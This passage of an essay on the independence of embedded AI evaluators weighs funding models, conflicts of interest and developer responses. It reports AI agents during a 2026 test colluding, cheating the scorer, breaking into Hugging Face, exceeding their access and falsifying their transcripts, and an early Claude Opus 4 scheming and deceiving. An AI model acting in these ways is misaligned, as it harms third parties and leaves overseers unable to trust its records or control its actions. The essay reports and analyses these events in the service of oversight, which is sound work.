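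Planted faults could test some of that judgment. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. A funding body could give evaluators a few such models each year and pay more to those who detected the faults, much as the Gujarat auditors earned more for accurate readings. Evaluators might then become good at finding planted faults but miss natural ones, so the planted faults would have to vary.

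Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to rechecking an evaluator's work than measurement is. The staff who repeated the readings in Gujarat could visit a factory unannounced, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer knowing, because the developer has to provide the computers, the checkpoint and the permission. OpenAI's sample clauses also treat an evaluator's own work as confidential, so a second evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to see what the first had done.

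Developers would still need some right to refuse an assigned evaluator, and each refusal would give them back a little control over who evaluates them. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year for complex settings such as financial audits, and these would suit AI as well.

### Other ways to pay

Direct payment is the quickest arrangement to set up, and the developer that creates the risk bears the cost. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether to renew the contract. A long contract that the developer can't cancel over a finding would help, since the evaluator could publish several harsh reports before risking any income. But the problem would return as the contract neared its end. A ban on renewal wouldn't fully solve it, because an evaluator known for leniency could still win work from other developers.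 Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reporting under the old system.

Donations let an evaluator work without being paid by developers, but they are hard to increase. Beth Barnes of METR wrote in a post on its funding that the organisation has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Some of those companies' employees are rich and worried about AI, and METR refuses their donations, which makes it more independent but makes fundraising harder.

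A levy would require every frontier developer to pay into a common fund, perhaps as a percentage of revenue. At 0.25%, it would currently cost Anthropic about as much per year as its existing commitment, and the amount would rise with the company's revenue. American public companies already pay a compulsory fee to support the board that inspects their auditors. Because the levy would be compulsory, a developer couldn't reduce its bill by objecting to a report.

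A levy works badly if the payers can leave. Before the 2008 crisis, the lender Washington Mutual was the largest payer to its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. Lenders could move to another regulator by changing their type of charter, so the agency had a reason to keep Washington Mutual happy. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI fund would have only a few large contributors, so if contributions were voluntary, it could lose a large share of its income when one of them left. If developers made up the fund's board, they could also jointly prefer evaluators who cause little trouble, which would bring back the problem of selection.

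Government funding removes the evaluator's need to please a developer, and only a government can give an assigned evaluator a legal right to enter. But governments have interests of their own. They want successful domestic AI companies, they buy AI systems themselves, and their priorities can change with an election. The US institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, after a change of administration. Civil-service pay can also make it hard to recruit people a frontier developer would hire.

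A government could instead license private evaluators and let developers pay them. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed a market of this kind in 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Experience in Gujarat suggests that a licence alone wouldn't prevent this. The regulator had certified the auditors there, but they still filed false reports for the factories that hired them.

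Insurance would give the job of inspection to a company that loses money when something goes wrong. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century to reduce claims from explosions. An AI insurer could likewise hire evaluators and charge a careless developer more. Unlike a consultant, it would have to pay claims for accidents that resulted from lenient inspections.

Having insurers hire the evaluators works best for accidents that are frequent enough to price and small enough to cover. An insurer might have good reason to prevent an AI agent from damaging a customer's database, but a policy that pays at most $1 billion gives it no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a much larger one. It could also decide that an unfamiliar risk isn't worth inspecting and exclude it from the policy. And it doesn't need to publish what its evaluators find,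 since it can protect itself by raising the premium.

Developers could adopt parts of the Gujarat design before any law required them to. They could pay several years' money in advance into a fund with nobody from a developer on its board. For each question, the board would list the qualified evaluators and choose one at random. A developer could refuse an evaluator over security or a conflict of interest, but would have to publish the number of refusals and the reasons. The fund would reserve part of its budget for a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of tests. With so few organisations on the list, the board might often draw the evaluator the developer would have picked, but that evaluator's next assignment would no longer depend on the developer's opinion of its report.

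## Other business, personal ties and staff movement between evaluators and developers

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, sets three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should refuse any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

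### The letter's conditions applied to five evaluators

The table applies these conditions to Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic's models, and to the four organisations with pilots at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | No frontier developer owns or governs it | No other significant business with one | No reward that depends on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) | Met | Not met | Unknown; the contract is not public |
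| METR | Met | Apparently met, though it uses developers' models free of charge | Apparently met; it takes no fees from developers |
| Apollo Research | Apparently met | Unknown | Met on paper, under OpenAI's policy |
| Transluce | Apparently met | Unknown | Met on paper, under OpenAI's policy |
| Goodfire | Doubtful; Anthropic invested in it in 2025 | Unknown | Met on paper, under OpenAI's policy |

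Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, took part in a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, in April 2025. Unless Anthropic has since sold its shares, it owns a small part of Goodfire. A minor shareholder is unlikely to direct Goodfire's research, but any conflict of interest would, unusually, favor harsher findings, since Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI.

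Anthropic's own test, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is similar to the letter's condition but can give a different result. Accenture isn't financially dependent on Anthropic, since it could lose all its Anthropic work without much trouble. But it fails the letter's condition, which rules out any other business with the developer, because it has a lot of other business with Anthropic.

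METR does well on the letter's conditions but less well on a strict reading of Anthropic's conditions, because its embedded team would have to stop work if Anthropic withdrew the team's access. Every embedded evaluator depends on its host in this way, so Anthropic presumably meant something narrower by "operationally".

### What Accenture sells for Anthropic

Accenture was helping to sell Anthropic's models well before it agreed to evaluate them. In March 2024 Anthropic announced a collaboration with Accenture and Amazon's cloud business that would train over 1,400 Accenture engineers to specialize in Anthropic's models. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

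Anthropic (2025) described several joint projects under that partnership, including a product to help chief information officers introduce Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and measure its benefits. Other projects were for banks, hospitals and government bodies. The companies also agreed to invest together in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design new products. Accenture would make Claude Code available to tens of thousands of its developers, which Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". The companies have since launched Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform.

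Safety is part of what Accenture sells. The 2025 announcement says the partnership will let businesses "use AI safely with confidence", and Accenture offers its clients full-scale deployment "with less risk". A report from Faculty that Claude was less safe than people thought would contradict its parent company's sales material.

Suppose Faculty finds that Claude, working as an agent, sometimes hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. A bank that was about to hire Accenture to install Claude might postpone the project, which would leave Accenture with less work for the staff it had trained. Anthropic could also steer future customers towards another consultancy, such as Cognizant, with which it has a similar partnership.

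If Accenture lost Claude projects over a harsh report, the lost profit could easily exceed what it earns from evaluating. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude projects bring in $1 billion a year and the evaluation contract $100 million, and that Accenture keeps 15% of each as profit. Losing a fifth of the Claude projects would reduce its profit by $30 million a year, twice what it makes on the evaluation. Nobody at Anthropic would have to threaten anything, because Accenture's managers can work this out themselves.

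Accenture also has a strong commercial incentive to find Claude's faults and have Anthropic fix them, because if it installs Claude at a bank and the model corrupts the bank's records, the bank will blame Accenture as well as Anthropic. But it has little incentive to tell the public about those faults. Anthropic told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*) that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. Faculty seems to be one of these, so the public may depend on two companies that sell Claude to decide what to publish about it.

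### The case for Accenture

In its September announcement, Anthropic presented Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, writing that its understanding of how businesses use AI "informs their safety approach". This argument has some merit. A laboratory test might place a model in a tidy imaginary company, while Accenture's consultants know how real companies grant permissions carelessly, connect the model to old software and stop reading its logs after a month. Accenture can also hire and train more people than a small nonprofit can.

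Accenture doesn't rely on any one developer. It announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), and it has run a business group with Google Cloud since 2018. If Faculty found a fault that only Claude had, Accenture's consultants could install ChatGPT or Gemini instead and lose fairly little.

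This defence is weaker for faults that all frontier models share, such as a tendency to behave better when they recognise a test. Clients can't avoid a shared fault by switching to another developer, and some might delay their AI projects altogether. Accenture would then lose business with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once. Its range of partners protects it from pressure by a single developer but gives it a larger stake in the success of AI generally. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro, so it could be judging several competing products that it also sells.

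A strict separation between Faculty and the sales business would reduce these problems. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not acknowledge the potential conflict, and that when it asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond. Accenture's plans for Faculty suggest that the two businesses are closely linked. When Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, it said Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would become chief technology officer of all of Accenture, and a person in that job normally wants the company's AI business to grow.

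Accenture could still separate the evaluators from everyone who sells Claude. It could set their bonuses without regard to its sales, keep draft reports away from staff who manage the Anthropic relationship, and have somebody outside the AI business decide the evaluators' promotions. At METR, researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects already have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That stops Anthropic's secrets from spreading within METR, but Accenture would also have to stop its sales staff from pressuring the evaluators.

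### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR does not sell products for Anthropic, but The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Sacks has criticised Anthropic for some time, and in October 2025 he accused it of using fear to obtain favourable regulation, but he could be right about METR's independence whatever his motives.

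Some of METR's funders have publicly known ties to investors in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supports METR. Individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, also support METR. METR's funding rules apply to AI companies and people who work at them, so they don't cover these connections to outside investors.

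It is much less clear that these ties affect METR's conclusions. A donor who owned Anthropic shares could lose money if METR published something alarming about the company, but to prevent this the donor would have to persuade METR to soften the report, and METR has other donors. The same donor might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI. METR could partly settle the matter by listing the large donors that hold significant stakes in the developers it assesses, and by promising that no donor will see a report before publication.

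METR has disclosed ties to AI developers' staff. It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. In the report NPR examined, METR wrote that some people directly involved in the project "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the possible bias.

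Friendships can influence an evaluation without anyone intending it. An evaluator may believe a friend's explanation of a strange result more readily than a stranger's, or find it awkward to write that the friend's team missed an obvious failure. But people also tell their friends things they would leave out of a formal answer, and an evaluator who knows nobody at a company may take weeks to learn which tests its staff distrust.

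METR and Anthropic also cooperate closely on unpaid work, such as METR's test of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell from this which words Anthropic changed, if any. An evaluator probably accepts more edits from a developer it knows well and will work with again than it would from a stranger.

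A rule against all personal ties would exclude too many people. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A narrower rule seems workable. METR could keep an evaluator off any question about the work of a partner, housemate, close friend or recent manager, and say in the report how many staff it excluded for this reason.

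### The report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire

A developer can end an evaluator's independence by buying it. thezvi relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. The price would have been at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors valued the company in February 2026.

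If the story is accurate, it reflects well on Goodfire's motives, as thezvi suggests, because founders and investors who gave up a fortune seem unlikely to slant a report for a consulting fee. But Goodfire could still sell later, because its investors will eventually want to sell their shares and OpenAI is now known to be a possible buyer. An unflattering report could make OpenAI less interested, or it could make other customers trust Goodfire more, which would raise the company's price.

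Developers buy companies of this kind. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. A contract for embedded evaluation could bar the two sides from discussing an acquisition during the work and for a year afterwards. It could also require the evaluator to disclose any earlier offer, so that readers would not learn of it third-hand, as they did with this one.

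### Changing jobs, disclosure and waiting periods

Developers also hire individual evaluators. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Beth Barnes moved in the other direction, from OpenAI to the evaluation project that became METR. These moves spread useful knowledge, but they also mean that evaluators may be writing about a future employer.

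Balesni and Korbak, both former evaluators, believe that OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If they are right, their experience as evaluators made them more open with outsiders once they worked for a developer. Their cases fit poorly with the usual worry about such moves, which is that an evaluator who wants a job at a company will judge it too leniently.

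*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through a large collection of CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement. If banks had been rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect fewer departures when regulators were strict. The researchers thought it more likely that tough, complicated regulation makes people who understand it valuable to banks. An AI evaluator might similarly impress a developer by finding a fault that the developer's own staff had missed.

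OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, Reuters reports, and the AEF-1 standard for evaluators includes questions about them. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust a report, but they are often bad at this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those whose pay rose when the guess was too high suggested about $20, and about $24 when this conflict was disclosed to the guessers.

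The guessers allowed for the advisers' bias, but by too little, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know about it. Perhaps the advisers felt that exaggerating was acceptable once everyone had been warned. The effect may be smaller in AI, because professional evaluators have reputations to lose and the students in the experiment did not. It is still a reason to avoid serious conflicts of interest where possible and to rely on disclosure only for those that remain.

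A waiting period removes some of the temptation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 generally bars an American accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. Another American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. An AI evaluator could similarly promise not to join a developer for a year after working inside it.

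Waiting periods are hard on small organisations. METR already struggles to recruit, and it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If researchers who had evaluated both companies had to wait a year before joining either, some good candidates might go straight to a developer instead. The rule would do less harm if it covered only the developer a person had evaluated and if a common fund paid part of their salary during the wait.

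To protect their trade secrets, the developers have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This is a sensible rule for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend on a single company for its most valuable access.

### Consulting fees and financial audits

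Accountants have argued for decades about whether auditors should do other business with the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen both audited and advised the energy company Enron, earning $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* concludes that "financial dependence undermines oversight". The Enron case alone can't show how often consulting fees corrupt an audit, or whether they caused this failure.

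Researchers could study the question properly from February 2001, when American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Two studies published the next year reached different conclusions.

In *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) collected auditors' fees from 3,074 of the first filings to disclose them and looked for signs that managers had adjusted their companies' profits. One sign was unusually large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Another was a profit that met or barely beat analysts' forecasts. Both signs were more common at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor. These companies' share prices also fell slightly on the day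 they disclosed the fees.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a more visible decision, whether to issue a "going concern" opinion. Auditors must issue one when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the coming year, though it can frighten lenders and anger the client. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received such an opinion for the first time. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, the clients that paid them most for other work should have received fewer warnings. The researchers found no significant relationship, and suggested that auditors fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client.

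Both studies were observational. Companies chose how much consulting to buy, and a fast-growing or complicated company may both buy more and have more unusual accounts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that much of the first study's result disappeared when they measured accruals differently and adjusted for company performance. DeFond and colleagues had only 96 warnings to study, so they could have missed a modest effect.

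The two results may both be right. A going concern opinion is a public yes-or-no judgment, and if an auditor fails to give one and the company goes bankrupt, everyone will know. An accrual is one of hundreds of small estimates that an auditor can accept without anybody noticing. Commercial ties might then influence the many small choices behind an evaluator's main conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

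AI evaluations require many small judgments. Faculty might have to decide whether an agent that deleted a log file was hiding something or tidying up, or whether 2% is a high rate of deception. If the audit research is a guide, Accenture's other business is more likely to bias decisions like these than the overall conclusion about whether Claude is dangerous. AI evaluators also lack much of the protection that DeFond and colleagues credited with keeping auditors independent. Investors have often sued auditors over bad audits, but it is uncertain who could sue Faculty over a bad evaluation.

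While researchers still disagreed about whether selling other services to audit clients compromised auditors' independence, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain services, including the design of financial information systems. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Accenture could not both sell Claude and evaluate it.

### Long placements and rotation

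Clubic notes that Anthropic admits its comparison of embedded evaluators with bank examiners is imperfect. The history of bank examiners offers reasons for caution about embedding evaluators as well as reasons to do it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report criticised examiners for deferring to the banks they supervised. One staff member told him of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

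There is better evidence for smaller state-chartered American banks, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a timetable set by law. The banks can't choose who examines them on a given turn, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) could compare the ratings that the same bank received from each supervisor about a year apart. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often.

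Banks reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses when it was the federal supervisors' turn to examine them than when it was the state supervisors' turn. More banks later failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The researchers attributed the difference between supervisors mainly to the states' concern for the local economy and partly to a shortage of resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

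For AI, this suggests that an evaluator's employer may matter more than their friends or where they hope to work next. Replacing one Faculty employee with another wouldn't change Accenture's interest in selling AI, just as a new state examiner would still work for a state that wanted its banks to lend. Having METR and Faculty answer the same question in alternate years would do more, because readers could see whether one was consistently milder.

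Alternation has a weakness that the bank study also shows. If one evaluator is strict and the other lenient, the developer can wait for the lenient one to undo a bad result. The evaluators could avoid this by publishing their methods and explaining any improvement in the developer's rating. They would also need to examine the same saved version of a model, because a developer may release several new models in a year, whereas a bank changes only a little.

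Rotating evaluators frequently wastes the knowledge they have built up. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that companies' accounts were of lower quality when their auditor had been in place for two or three years than for four to eight, and found no decline after nine years or more. Evaluators can't take three years to learn a frontier developer's systems, which change much faster than a company's bookkeeping. But OpenAI's pilots of six weeks or four months are probably too short for evaluators either to lose their independence or to become fully competent.

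An evaluator could keep most of the knowledge gained in a longer placement by replacing its people gradually. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If it swapped two of them every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and four would always know the systems from earlier work. METR could also ask newcomers to write down whatever seemed strange about Anthropic's habits in their first month, before they got used to them.

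## What developers did after outside evaluators reported

An evaluator can have plenty of access, no conflicts of interest and the right to publish, and still have no effect if the developer ignores the report. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Developers have changed models and working practices after outsiders reported problems, but in most of these cases they also had other reasons to act.

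### A scale of outcomes

A developer's response to an evaluation can stop at any of five points:

1. **Found.** The evaluator identifies a problem and tells the developer.
2. **Acknowledged.** The developer confirms the problem in a document that outsiders can read.
3. **Fixed.** The developer changes the model or its safeguards, and new tests show that the problem has gone or shrunk.
4. **Release delayed or changed.** The developer postpones or cancels a release, or limits what the model can do and who can use it.
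5. **Practice changed for good.** The developer trains, tests or monitors later models differently too.

Fixing a dangerous flaw within a day may prevent more harm than postponing a release by a week, so a higher-numbered outcome isn't always better. The fifth outcome takes years to confirm. OpenAI, for example, might abandon a rule it adopted in August 2026 the first time the rule threatens a deadline.

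The evaluator deserves credit for a developer's action only if the developer would otherwise have done less or acted later. This is hard to establish because developers rarely publish what they had already planned.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved.

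Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

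The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also ended the period under investigation on 13 July. The agents later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the investigators had no mandate to examine that.

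The Decoder reports that METR had said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI initially offered two days. When the investigators arrived, they found about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and a partial copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts during the visit and the full message board late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material.

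OpenAI invited the evaluators back for 5 and 6 August, when they checked how much of the attack their transcripts covered. They took 15 messages about Hugging Face from a random sample and found the agent that had written the message in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then collected around 1,200 transcripts through a simple text search and invited the evaluators back again for 15 and 16 August.

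This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records. On this last visit, they also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have missed this, and the public would have had a much less reliable account of the attack.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

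Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw, and its creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of cases the flaw can't be used that way. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any answer they got that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test never checked transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their stolen answers on the first day and passed.

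The agents cooperated to a degree that would have been hard to predict by testing them individually. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but more than 90% of those already active on the board joined once it was under way, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

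At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, included a command whose recorded output was false. All the cases the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But a developer's staff read the same transcripts, so successful tampering would have deceived them too. The investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler falsification.

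### How far to trust the report

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, so the three investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked what it could. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, without making clear that the disguise was deceptive.

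GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though three people could not have read that much material in six days.

Some of the findings are firmer than others. The text search that produced the main set of transcripts matched 1,196 agents, and anyone with the data could repeat it. The figure of 700 attackers came from an AI classifier, which could have miscounted. The accounts of particular agents' goals are weaker still, because an AI chose most of the examples and often summarised them too.

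The investigators also admitted to a conflict, because they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The report's readers couldn't have measured the effect.

OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, from more than 100 in the private version. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The investigators, however, praised OpenAI's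 staff as forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem well before July. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board used by agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took it offline and removed their credentials. It resumed testing two days later, and the attack began within the week.

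OpenAI therefore needed someone who understood what its agents' communication meant and had the authority to stop the test, not an outsider to discover that they were communicating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, and according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026) restarted that run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident. It also announced more lasting changes:

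- Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the Astra class, this applies to all work with tools.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- OpenAI is isolating risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.
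- New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority to give them.

OpenAI tested its current monitors on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve these monitors, so they are likely to be less effective against a new attack. The investigators had no mandate to check OpenAI's claim.

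OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes without METR and Redwood. It began containing the agents on 20 July, nine days before it reached an agreement with the investigators. It announced the training pause on 18 August, the day before they submitted their final full draft. It cited the capabilities of Astra, its next model, as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, but didn't name any measure that came from the assessment.

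The investigators showed OpenAI that its first set of transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI then assembled a much better one. They also gave the public an account by people whom OpenAI didn't employ. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. This seems right, since the main model would never have reached a pre-release tester. An embedded evaluator might have seen the warning signs in May or June. But OpenAI's on-call staff did see one of them, so the evaluator would also have needed a way to get the test stopped.

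### Models that developers changed

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in situations where the goal in the model's instructions conflicted with the wishes of its developers or users. Apollo found such high rates of scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025).

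Anthropic didn't release that version. It continued training, reported that the final model's rate of deception was in line with that of other models, and released it in May 2025. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic would very likely have tried to correct the fault anyway. It wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched its own, and it had already traced much of the trouble to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions. It also doesn't normally release early versions. Apollo didn't test the final version, so the public had only Anthropic's own report that the correction had worked.

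Government testers had a clearer effect later that year. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined them with a method of misleading the AI itself, and this attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

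OpenAI's own staff had not found these flaws, though they would surely have fixed them if they had. The attack required both conventional hacking and knowing how to manipulate a model, and few teams can do both. The testers probably got the flaws fixed sooner than OpenAI would have alone, and perhaps before a criminal found them. No other case here is better evidence that an outside evaluator made a difference.

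The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological weapons and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded to some by changing its systems, to others by enforcing its policies differently, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It didn't say how many weaknesses remained, so it is hard to know what share of the reports led to a lasting fix. Anthropic worked with the same two institutes and reported that it restructured its safeguards in response to one general method of defeating them, instead of just blocking that method.

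Government evaluators had an advantage in these cases because they could bring security specialists and, in the British case, knowledge of weapons that a private firm might lack. Their findings were also easy to act on, because developers can block an attack and then repeat the attack to see if the block works. Developers have no such simple remedy when an evaluator reports that a model deceives people under pressure.

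### When the evaluator reviews the company's reasoning

In 2025 Anthropic prepared a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and asked METR and an internal team to review it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic published both reviews. It had released the models by then, so METR's review could not have delayed their release. The review may have influenced how Anthropic wrote later reports, and Anthropic has continued to invite METR to review them.

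One of these later reviews led to a more serious disagreement. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the time the threshold is crossed, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

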